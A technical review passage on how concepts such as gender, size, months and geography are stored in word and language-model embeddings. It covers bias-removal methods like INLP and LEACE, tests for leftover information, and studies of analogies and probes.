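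They left out words that should keep their gender, such as *mother*. For every other word, they measured the old bias, which is its dot product with *he* minus *she* in an ordinary version of the same embedding. They then ran three tests:

- **Clustering.** A program sorted the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups of nearby vectors. The score is the share of words whose group matches their old bias.
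- **Prediction.** A non-linear SVM learned the old bias from 1,000 words and predicted it for 4,000 others.
- **Neighbours.** For each word, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had a male bias, and correlated this number with the word's own old bias.

| Test | word2vec | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Prediction | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
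| Neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give 50% on the first two tests, so most of the old bias was still recoverable. Male and female first names also kept significant associations with career and family words in both embeddings.

### Why stereotyped words stay together

Deleting a direction barely changes how close two similarly stereotyped words are. If g_v and g_w are the coordinates of two words on the deleted direction, their squared distance afterwards is

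|v′ − w′|² = |v − w|² − (g_v − g_w)².

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *nurse* and *receptionist* both have a gender coordinate of 0.2 and *captain* has one of −0.2. The squared distance from *nurse* is 0.8 to *receptionist* and 1.6 to *captain*. Deleting the gender coordinate leaves the squared distance to *receptionist* unchanged and reduces the one to *captain* to 1.44, so *nurse* is still closer to *receptionist*.

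Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's bias but does not determine it. A program that screens job applications could still learn to favour men by relying on words stereotypically associated with men, without using *he* or *she*.

The tests do not show what kind of information remains. The most male-biased words in the word2vec vocabulary included *rookie*, *training_camp* and *journeyman*, and the most female-biased included *mums*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*. Several of the male-biased words are about sport and several of the female-biased words are about clothing or motherhood, so grouping words by topic would classify many of them correctly. The clustering and prediction scores also cover only the most biased words, not the whole vocabulary.

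### The reply from the authors of INLP

Ravfogel, Gonen, Goldberg and colleagues responded with INLP in *Null It Out*. They argued that earlier methods deleted too few directions and chose them by intuition. INLP uses the *he*–*she* direction only to label words, and learns from the labels which directions to delete. They ran it for 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words, then repeated the 2019 tests.

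A linear SVM's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The agreement between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%, where 0% means no agreement. First names were no longer significantly associated with career and family words. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

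Part of that correlation would probably remain after any deletion that preserves meaning, because the test labels neighbours by their old bias. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of *chemist*, which will still count as male-biased if scientific words originally had a male bias, because it is close to other scientific words.

The choice of probe also made a large difference. After INLP, the neural network recovered gender from the vectors, but the type of non-linear SVM that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors.

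### Causes of residual information

A successful probe shows that the information is still there, but not why. The cause matters because deleting more directions helps only in some cases.

#### The same concept stored twice

Suppose each word vector is (S + N₁, S + N₂), where S is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and N₁ and N₂ are independent noise. Deleting the first axis leaves S + N₂, a second copy of the concept. Deleting the mean-difference direction, (1, 1), leaves only N₁ − N₂, because S cancels. A second copy is therefore a problem mainly for directions picked by hand.

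*Null It Out* describes gender as spanning dozens to hundreds of directions. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten directions learned by INLP with ten differences between gendered word pairs. Deleting the learned directions lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting the pair differences lowered it only to 80.7%.

This comparison shows that the pairs missed a lot, but it doesn't show that gender requires dozens of dimensions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single mean projection protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Most of INLP's other effects appeared only after linear probes had failed, so the researchers doubt that the later rounds remove subtler forms of gender bias. INLP did produce better WEAT scores.

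#### A correlated concept that reveals it

Someone who can't read a concept from the vectors overall may still be able to read it if they know a related fact. *Null It Out* gives the example of biographies where gender is unreadable across the whole collection but still readable among nurses alone. To address this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.

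LEACE has the same weakness. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, LEACE passed two standard checks, but a probe that took a correlated label into account reached an AUROC of 0.771 in one setting and between 0.860 and 0.900 in another. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports a similar gap from training a separate linear probe for each class of the main task.

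Ordinary probes can also make the opposite mistake of counting permitted information as leakage. If most nurses in the data are women and the vectors still represent profession, a probe can predict gender from profession alone. Removing that clue would also remove some of the information about profession.

#### A direction from too few words

A mean difference computed from a short word list is partly noise, so deleting it leaves some of the true difference behind. Suppose the two class means are 0.5 apart and the average squared distance of a word from its class mean is 1. With n words per class, the error in the estimated difference has an average squared length of 2/n.

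With 25 words per class, the error in the estimated difference between the classes has a length of about 0.28. If the words spread evenly in all 300 dimensions, this error is nearly perpendicular to the true difference. The estimated direction is then about 30 degrees off, and deleting that direction leaves about half of the true difference. With 2,500 words per class, the direction is about 3 degrees off, and 6% of the difference remains.

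More labelled words are the obvious remedy, provided that they resemble the words on which the embedding will be used.

#### Non-linear traces

Suppose a concept affects only one axis, with the words of class A at −1 and +1 and those of class B at −3 and +3. Both classes have mean 0, so neither mean projection nor LEACE changes anything. DensRay would not select this axis either, because the average squared distance is 10 between the classes and 20 within them, which gives the axis a score of −10.

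Yet size alone separates the classes, because the square of the coordinate is 1 for class A and 9 for class B. A non-linear probe can learn this rule. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four words correctly, by putting a threshold at 2, but training with a convex loss does not favor this threshold. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar two-dimensional example, in which a curved boundary separates two groups of two points after LEACE.

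Non-linear traces vary widely in strength. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes using a linear method to remove nuisance features, such as text length, from preference scores in 13 tasks. Linear probes then found no trace of these features in any task. Non-linear probes found traces in seven tasks, but these accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variance, down from 20% to 57% before the removal. By contrast, the neural network still reached 85% accuracy on GloVe vectors after INLP, far above chance.

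Removing non-linear traces is harder than detecting them. *LEACE* notes that methods designed to defeat one kind of non-linear classifier have not generalised well to others. Another approach equalises the classes' variances as well as their means, which would work in the example above. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested such a method, QLEACE, by measuring how hard it is for a network to learn the classes afterwards. For simple feedforward networks, QLEACE generally made learning harder than LEACE did. For ConvNeXt, a type of image-recognition network, the classes were easier to learn after QLEACE than after any other deletion method in the comparison.

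#### Linear removal that strengthens a non-linear trace

In one case, removing the linear information made the rest easier to read. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, studied scores that language software assigns to texts. These scores can depend on surface features, such as which words appear, instead of the quality they are meant to measure. Weon and Kang trained a linear model to predict each score s from the surface features, then subtracted the prediction ĝ from s.

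They then tested whether a probe could recover a yes-or-no judgement based only on the surface features. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from the other, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.627 to 0.451, close to the chance level of 0.5. The AUROC of a random forest, a non-linear classifier, rose from 0.581 to 0.827.

The likely reason is that nearly all the original scores were close to 0 or 1. If ĝ is 0.7, subtracting it turns these scores into −0.7 and 0.3. If ĝ is 0.3, the results are −0.3 and 0.7. The new score then reveals which prediction was subtracted, but not through a single threshold:

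| Score after subtraction | Share with a positive surface judgement |
|---|---|
| −1.10 to −0.50 | 93.1% |
| −0.50 to −0.15 | 26.0% |
| −0.15 to 0.15 | 26.5% |
| 0.15 to 0.50 | 88.3% |
| 0.50 to 1.10 | 34.5% |

Weon and Kang could not test this explanation directly, because only 6.5% of the scores lay away from the two extremes. But it fits their results on three other question-answering datasets without such extreme scores, where the random forest's AUROC fell after the subtraction.

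The result needs some care when applied to embeddings, because Weon and Kang's subtraction changed a single number using information from outside it, and so could add information about the surface features. A projection uses only the word vector, so it cannot add information about a concept, though it may make existing information easier for a particular probe to find.

A non-linear method removed the trace in SNLI. It divided the examples into about 20 groups with similar surface features and replaced each score with its rank within its group. The random forest's AUROC then fell to 0.506, but the scores lost their original scale.

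### Four measures for a concept subspace

Testing only the complement is not enough, because the subspace may also fail to contain the concept or may contain other concepts. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) proposes four measures based on linear probes: retention and leakage for the concept itself, and purity and interference for a second concept that the subspace should not contain.

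The best and worst cases come from two baselines, a probe's result on the full vectors and the result of always guessing the most common class. The numbers below are for a gender subspace in BERT's vectors for short biographies, with profession as the second concept.

| Measure | Definition | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy on the concept inside the subspace | Full vectors: 99.1% | Guessing: 53.5% |
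| Leakage | Accuracy on the concept in the complement | Guessing: 53.5% | Full vectors: 99.1% |
| Purity | Error on the second concept inside the subspace | Guessing: 70.0% | Full vectors: 25.3% |
| Interference | Error on the second concept in the complement | Full vectors: 25.3% | Guessing: 70.0% |

These limits are approximate, because a probe with fewer dimensions sometimes generalises slightly better than one with all of them. The measures are also of little use if the full vectors barely represent the concept, because leakage will then be low for any subspace.

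Naowarat and colleagues use separate data for finding the subspace, training the probes and testing them. Many earlier studies used the same data for the first two steps, which guarantees that LEACE has no linear leakage. With separate data, the test also measures whether the subspace works on new examples.

#### Gender and profession in BERT

The next table compares several ways of finding a subspace. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) use the weights of a linear classifier. The class-mean method uses the covariance between the vectors and the class labels, which for gender amounts to mean projection. All figures are percentages.

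| Method | Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Gender | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Logistic regression | Gender | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| LDA | Gender | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Class means | Gender | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | Gender | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Logistic regression | Profession | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
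| Class means | Profession | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | Profession | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |

Logistic regression and LEACE both find a subspace from which a probe can predict gender almost perfectly. When the logistic regression subspace is deleted, however, a probe can still predict gender with 98.7% accuracy. Naowarat and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy and warn against drawing conclusions about how a model represents a concept from high retention alone. Another subspace with equally high retention may have a different structure.

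With two classes, LDA and LEACE use the same weights to read the concept, so their retention for gender is equal. But after LDA deletes along the classifier's direction, gender can still be predicted from the other dimensions with 99.0% accuracy. That accuracy is 58.6% after LEACE, which deletes along the difference between the class means.

The probe's 58.6% accuracy on new biographies is still above the 53.5% from guessing, so LEACE left a little gender information behind. It left more after BERT was trained further to predict professions, when a probe predicted gender from LEACE's complement with 68.5% accuracy.

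A random direction matches the purity figures for gender, at 70.0%, because one dimension can hardly distinguish 28 professions. The larger subspaces for profession are more informative. Inside the class-mean subspace, a probe got gender wrong only 0.8% of the time, probably because professions differ in their share of women, so their means also differ in gender.

Interference also depends on which concept is deleted. Deleting LEACE's profession subspace raised the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, while deleting its gender subspace raised the error on professions only from 25.3% to 26.5%. Low interference from deleting one concept is therefore no evidence that deleting the other will also cause little interference.

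#### Speech sounds and speakers in HuBERT

Naowarat and colleagues ran the same tests on HuBERT, a speech model from 2021 with 768-dimensional vectors. The two concepts were the phone, or speech sound, with 39 classes, and the speaker's identity. They found the subspaces using recordings of 40 people, then trained and tested the probes on recordings of 40 other people.

LEACE contained phones fairly well, with 82.6% retention compared with 87.8% for the full vectors. Leakage was 29.6%, well above the 7.8% from guessing. The phones were the same in all three datasets, so the leak may come from differences in how new speakers pronounce them.

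Speaker identity was much harder to confine to the subspace. Retention was 48.9%, compared with 79.9% for the full vectors, and leakage was 54.4%, compared with 2.7% from guessing. When Naowarat and colleagues found the subspace using the same recordings that trained the probe, leakage fell to the guessing level. The directions that distinguish one group of 40 people are evidently not enough to distinguish another.

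They then used recordings of 1,172 people and let LEACE's subspace grow. Purity and interference refer to phones.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |

When the speaker subspace had 500 dimensions, almost two thirds of the space, speaker identity still leaked slightly into the other dimensions. A probe could also identify phones from the speaker subspace with about 70% accuracy. At 700 dimensions, speaker identification from the other dimensions was close to chance, but the error on phones had risen from 12.2% to 36.6%.

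The difficulty probably applies to other concepts with an open-ended set of classes, such as faces or languages. Sentiment and grammatical number have a few fixed classes, which makes a compact subspace more plausible. A researcher still has to test the subspace on words that were not used to find it.

### A test protocol

The following procedure adapts these tests to a word embedding:

1. Divide the labelled words into three groups, keeping related forms such as *nurse* and *nurses* together. Use one group to find the subspace, another to train the probes and the third to test them.
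2. Measure a probe's accuracy on the full vectors, on a random subspace of the same size, and after shuffling the labels. If the concept is hardly readable from the full vectors, stop there.
3. Train new linear probes inside the subspace and in its complement, and compute retention and leakage.
4. Train several kinds of non-linear probe in the complement.
5. Repeat the probes within each category of any correlated concept, for example among medical words only.
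6. Compute purity and interference for every concept that the deletion should preserve.
7. If a probe still finds the concept, find the subspace again using the words that trained the probe. If the leak disappears, the original subspace did not generalise.

The probes in step 3 must be new, since an old one may fail just because the vectors have changed. If an edit shrinks a coordinate to a tenth of its size, a new probe can work as before with ten times the weight on that coordinate. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) describes an edit of this kind for language models. New linear probes averaged 89.3% accuracy both before and after the edit.

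Step 4 calls for several probes because each can miss something. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports results from three kinds of probe on the same edited tweet vectors, where guessing would be right 50.1% of the time. A neural network reached 52.9%, a non-linear SVM 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%.

Each outcome supports a different statement about the concept:

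| Outcome | What one may say | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High retention and high leakage | The subspace contains the concept, but so does the rest of the space | Logistic regression for gender in BERT |
| Leakage that disappears when the subspace comes from the probe's own training data | The subspace fits particular examples and does not generalise | LEACE for speakers in HuBERT |
| Linear probes fail, a non-linear probe succeeds | The linear information is gone, but the concept is still readable | INLP for gender in GloVe |
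| Probes fail overall but succeed within categories | The concept is hidden only from someone who does not know the category | LEACE in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* |
| High interference | Deleting the concept also damages another one | LEACE for profession in BERT |
| Every probe fails, overall and within categories | None of these probes can read the concept on words like those in the test | – |

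## What the geometry shows about how concepts are stored

If a direction orders animals by size, the embedding may store size as a quantity of its own. The direction could also summarise which other words occur near the animals' names, or result mostly from a researcher's choice of word list. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the word list or the corpus changes.

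### Placing words on a scale

Cosine similarity gives any two words a single score, while people compare things in one respect at a time. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested whether lines between opposite words capture such judgements. For size, they subtracted the vectors for *small*, *little* and *tiny* from each of those for *large*, *big* and *huge*, then averaged the nine differences, which gives the difference between the two class means. An animal's size score is the dot product of its vector with this average.

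They used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors to study nine categories, including animals, professions, sports, world cities and first names, and 17 features, including size, danger, cost and wealth. They tested the 52 pairings of category and feature that made sense, and 25 people rated the items for each pairing.

The median correlation between the scores and the ratings was 0.47, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.21 and 0.65. The scores ordered 65% of item pairs the same way people did, compared with 50% for guessing. The match was statistically significant in 32 of the 52 cases.

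The correlation was highest for first names by gender (0.94) and lowest for cities by cost (−0.15) and professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors (−0.12). Disagreement among the raters explains little of this, because ratings from two random halves of the raters typically had a correlation of 0.94.

Failures like these are weak evidence that the embedding lacks the information. The information may be there even though the line did not capture it, as was the case for two of Erk and Apidianaki's scales.

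Grand and colleagues also tried using only one end of each scale. Scores based on *large*, *big* and *huge* alone, and on the equivalent words for other features, had a median correlation of only 0.06. *Big* and *small* are both common adjectives, and their vectors reflect this as well as size. Subtracting one from the other cancels what they share, so the size scale is the difference between two lists of words rather than the vector of any single word.

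A few extreme items, such as whales and mice, do not account for the successes. In the 32 significant cases, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, and the raters also agreed slightly less about the remaining items.

Grand and colleagues conclude that people's mental dictionaries must contain this knowledge too, because people also keep track of which words occur together. The experiment shows that someone could learn it from text, but not that people acquire or store it that way.

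### Emotions and personality traits in one space

Researchers usually measure emotions and personality traits with separate questionnaires, so the results are hard to compare. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026) represents both as directions in a single GloVe embedding. The reference axes are valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control), which were fitted by linear regression to human ratings of 13,915 words. The fitted scores correlate with the ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.58 for arousal and 0.67 for dominance. With so many words and at most 80 coefficients, overfitting can't explain much of these correlations.

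Plisiecki then fitted a direction for each of 27 emotions to about 58,000 labelled Reddit comments and measured the cosine between each direction and each axis. Joy, admiration and love came out as pleasant, and anger, fear and embarrassment as unpleasant. Across the emotions, the dominance coordinates had a correlation of 0.96 with the valence coordinates, so dominance added almost nothing. An axis can therefore match its own ratings well and still largely duplicate another axis.

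The personality results are weaker. The test measures each of five traits with 60 statements that people agree or disagree with about themselves. Plisiecki used the answers of 307,313 people to calculate how strongly each statement is associated with its trait, then fitted a direction that predicts this strength from the statement's words. As expected, conscientiousness came out as pleasant and calm, and neuroticism as unpleasant and tense.

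Each regression has only 60 data points, so the number of people is misleading. For conscientiousness, a fit with 20 coefficients reached a correlation of 0.72, but fitting 20 coefficients to 60 random values would typically give about 0.58. The conscientiousness result was still statistically significant, while the one for agreeableness was not (p = 0.27).

The words at the ends of the directions also show the influence of the statements. The low end of openness has political and legislative vocabulary, apparently because liberal views count toward openness on the questionnaire. The low end of extraversion has adverbs such as *efficiently* and *smoothly*, which have no obvious connection to introverts and which Plisiecki attributes to the corpus.

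### Directions from co-occurrence counts

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from co-occurrence counts, so every direction in their vectors must reflect a pattern in those counts. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked out which patterns are learned first. They replaced the word2vec loss with a simpler formula that is nearly equal to it when the vectors are short, then solved the training exactly for that formula. In their tests, the simplified method gave results very similar to word2vec's.

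The matrix that this method approximates has the entries

Mᵢⱼ = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)],

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together. This is close to PMI for moderate associations. If two words occur together twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. For ten times as often, the values are 1.64 and 2.30.

Training learns the eigenvectors of M one subspace at a time, strongest first, until it has used all the embedding's dimensions. Each eigenvector v has one entry per word, and word i gets the coordinate √|λ|·vᵢ on that axis, where λ is the eigenvalue. These coordinates are determined only up to a rotation of the whole embedding table. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, each of the strongest subspaces corresponded to a recognisable topic.

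#### Why analogies work

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why *king* − *man* + *woman* lands near *queen*, which the theory so far does not. The paper derives this result by assuming that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others.

Take two attributes, with invented numbers. Let g be 1 for male words and −1 for female ones, and let r be 1 for royal words and −1 for others. Suppose that sharing a gender multiplies the chance of two words occurring together by 1.6, and differing in gender multiplies it by 0.4. For royalty, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum:

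PMI = −0.24 + 0.69gg′ + 0.20rr′,

where g′ and r′ belong to the second word. Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors of the form (0.83g, 0.45r), since 0.83² ≈ 0.69 and 0.45² ≈ 0.20. The words then have these positions:

| Word | g | r | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *king* | 1 | 1 | (0.83, 0.45) |
| *queen* | −1 | 1 | (−0.83, 0.45) |
| *man* | 1 | −1 | (0.83, −0.45) |
| *woman* | −1 | −1 | (−0.83, −0.45) |

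The vector *king* − *man* + *woman* is (−0.83, 0.45), which is exactly *queen*. Gender has the longer axis because it affects co-occurrence more.

The logarithm matters. Without it, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is

(1 + 0.6gg′)(1 + 0.2rr′) = 1 + 0.6gg′ + 0.2rr′ + 0.12grg′r′.

The last term adds a coordinate proportional to gr, which is 1 for *king* and *woman* and −1 for *queen* and *man*. On that coordinate, *king* − *man* + *woman* gives 3, while *queen* is −1. An embedding with few dimensions leaves this weak term out, but a larger one includes it, which makes the analogy less accurate. On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, embeddings that Korchinski and colleagues built from Wikipedia counts did better with the logarithm than without it.

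The model also explains an earlier finding that analogies still work when every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as *king* and *queen*, is removed. Each word's gender affects how often it occurs with thousands of other words, so a few missing counts barely change the strongest eigenvectors. In simulations, analogies also held with random noise in the counts and with 85% of the vocabulary removed.

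This is good evidence that a gender direction summarises which words appear near each other, but weaker evidence that words really have separate attributes, because the theory assumes that they do. Real attributes also depend on each other, so their axes may not be as neatly separated.

#### Months on a circle

Some concepts do not lie along a line. The months, for example, form a circle in the 2026 work on symmetry by Karkada and colleagues.

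To see where the circle comes from, give month i the angle θᵢ, starting with January at 0 degrees and adding 30 degrees for each month. If co-occurrence depends only on the gap, then Mᵢⱼ = C(θᵢ − θⱼ) for some function C. Multiplying this matrix by the list of cosines gives, for month i,

Σ C(γ) cos(θᵢ − γ) = cos θᵢ Σ C(γ) cos γ + sin θᵢ Σ C(γ) sin γ,

where γ runs over the twelve gaps. The last sum is zero, because a gap forwards and the same gap backwards have equal C and opposite sines. The cosines are therefore an eigenvector, and the same calculation works for the sines, with the same eigenvalue. Each month gets the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) times a constant, which puts it on a circle.

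No line puts the months in calendar order. If the circle has radius 1, January is at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5) and December at (0.87, −0.5). Along the line from July to January, February and December both have the value 0.87, and April and October both have the value 0. Tilting the line by 7.5 degrees removes the ties, but the months with the highest values are then January, February, December, March and November, in that order.

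Comparing labelled word lists could easily hide the circular arrangement of the months. If a researcher compares December, January and February with June, July and August, the mean difference lies along the line from July to January and separates the lists perfectly. Comparing the spring months with the autumn months gives a perpendicular direction, which separates those lists just as well. Both directions are real, but the choice of lists determines which one the researcher finds, and neither alone represents the months.

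A linear probe can accurately read a concept that does not lie on a straight line. Historical years, for example, form an open curve that bends through many dimensions, with slow waves along the main axes and faster ones along the rest. A linear probe can still read the year by adding up these waves, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues show that the error shrinks as the probe uses more principal components.

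Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia matrix for 25,000 words, built 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest, and found that the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out *May*, which is also a verb). Only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries are for pairs of months, and the use of other words, such as *ski* and *beach*, also varies with the season. Adding a small set of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but adding number words was not.

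### Reading facts about the world from word vectors

If words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, the vectors may contain a good deal of geographic information. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measures how much. It responds to Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who trained linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from a language model. They took this as evidence that the model represents the world rather than merely collecting superficial statistics.

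Barenholtz repeated the analysis on the same 39,585 places and 37,539 people without a language model, representing each name by the average of its words' vectors. On names not seen in training, the probes predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

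Averaging words does not distinguish between two places called Paris, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec. It has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers the names that have a Wikipedia2Vec article vector and adds two language models from 2023.

| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
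|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

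Pythia's median error on coordinates is half that of the article vectors, although their R² values match. R² depends heavily on a few huge errors and improves little when small errors shrink.

#### What the probes pick up

Many ordinary words are weakly associated with location. The vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, western places to American universities such as *ucla* and *purdue*, and southern places to words such as *dengue*. A probe can combine these associations into a fair guess of a place's coordinates.

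Such clues mostly identify the country. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting when a person died from the century alone gives an R² of almost exactly 1. Rough sorting can therefore produce a high R². Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.36 for Llama-2, 0.25 for the article vectors and 0.07 for GloVe.

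Barenholtz also trained the probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, where every probe did worse than always guessing the average. This is evidence against a flat map that a linear probe could extend to new regions. It does not rule out a curved map, which the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts for places.

Barenholtz used the same method with static vectors to identify which of 12 emotions a character feels in stories that avoid naming the emotion. The best directions from the three embeddings identified the correct emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Directions computed from the emotion words alone, without any stories, did so 28% to 33% of the time.

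#### Why readability is not a world model

A table of word vectors only lists numbers and has no process that could use a map. The probe learns from the true coordinates how to convert those numbers into latitudes. If this is enough for an R² of 0.5 to 0.8, a similar score for a language model's vectors does not by itself show that the model has a map or uses one.

The argument does not show that language models lack a world model. Llama-2's median error was less than a third of the article vectors', even though each article vector was already matched to the right place. Llama-2-7B is also far smaller and older than current models. Barenholtz recommends reporting every probe result alongside the result for static vectors, and checking whether the extra accuracy is just finer sorting. Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. Huang and Hahn, for example,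 replaced one block of a model's vector to see whether its answers changed.

### Separate subspaces for meaning and spelling

A language model's vector for a word records much more than the word's meaning, including its spelling, which the model needs because it predicts text piece by piece. If this other information interferes with vector arithmetic, the arithmetic should work better in a subspace devoted to meaning.

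Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this on Llama-2-7b, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions. They relied on attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier positions in a text. In previous work, they had found that some heads copy a word's meaning and others its exact tokens. Each head h reads from a vector with one matrix, V_h, and writes the result with another, O_h. Adding up the products for the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads gives one matrix,

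L = Σ O_hV_h,

which they call a concept lens. The 80 strongest token-copying heads give a token lens in the same way.

For capital cities, Feucht and colleagues ran phrases such as "She travelled to Athens" through the model and kept the vector at the last token. They then computed L·*Athens* − L·*Greece* + L·*China*, where L is the lens, and checked whether the nearest vector among the words in the task was L·*Beijing*. Accuracy was 80% with the concept lens and 47% with the raw vectors. For changes of spelling such as *code* to *coding*, accuracy was about 80% with the token lens and about 30% with the raw vectors.

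Both lens matrices have full rank and stretch some directions more than others, so they are neither strict projections nor rotations. But accuracy held up when Feucht and colleagues kept only the strongest 256 directions of each matrix, about 6% of the space.

The division has exceptions, though. Analogies involving plural nouns worked with either lens, while those involving verb endings, such as *search* to *searches*, worked only with the token lens. For three kinds of grammatical analogy, including comparatives such as *big* to *bigger*, neither lens did better than the sum of all the model's heads.

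Some relations cannot work as offsets in any subspace. If adding a vector v turns *possible* into *impossible* and also turns *impossible* into *possible*, then v = −v, so v is zero. Relations that give many words the same answer, such as a word's first letter, have a similar problem. If adding the same offset to *snake* and *spoon* gives *S* both times, the two words must have the same vector.

This experiment is stronger evidence for a stored concept than a probe could provide. The matrices come from the model's own weights, and the model uses those heads to copy words, so the subspace does not depend on a list of labelled capitals. Feucht and colleagues speculate that later layers also do word arithmetic in this subspace, but have not tested this.

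### Relations as rotations

Many newer models produce sentence vectors of length 1, which lie on a sphere. Adding a fixed offset to such a vector moves it off the sphere. Freenor and Alvarez (2026), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, instead describe a change such as negation as a movement along the surface. Their method, Rotor-Invariant Shift Estimation (RISE), has three steps:

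1. For each pair of sentences, rotate the space so that the original sentence lies on a fixed reference axis, and apply the same rotation to the changed sentence.
2. Record the direction and length of the arc between them, and average this over all pairs.
3. For a new sentence, rotate the average arc back to that sentence's position and follow it along the sphere.

On the unit circle, RISE turns a sentence by a fixed angle. If negation moves one sentence from 20 to 50 degrees, RISE would move another from 100 to 130 degrees. If we instead add the offset between the first two points, (−0.30, 0.42), to the point at 100 degrees, we get a vector of length 1.49 at about 108 degrees, so the sentence turns by only about 8 degrees.

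Freenor and Alvarez tested negation, conditionality (adding an "if") and politeness in seven languages, including English, Tamil and Zulu. A language model wrote 1,000 sentence pairs for each change in each language. The researchers learned each change in one language and applied it in all seven, using three embedding models. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality and 0.762 for politeness.

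Two simpler methods serve as baselines for RISE. Like RISE, the mean difference averages arcs on the sphere, but it does not rotate them to a common axis. Procrustes alignment fits one rotation for all sentences.

| Method | English grammar pairs | English meaning pairs | Transfer between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Mean difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
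| Procrustes | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

RISE and the mean difference perform about the same, so rotating to a common axis seems to add little. The only method that is a rotation in the ordinary sense, applying the same orthogonal matrix to every sentence embedding, transfers badly between languages. The mean difference method also moves embeddings along the sphere, so the comparison does not include plain vector addition.

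The scores are also hard to judge without the score of a baseline that predicts no change. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their embeddings may already have a high cosine similarity.

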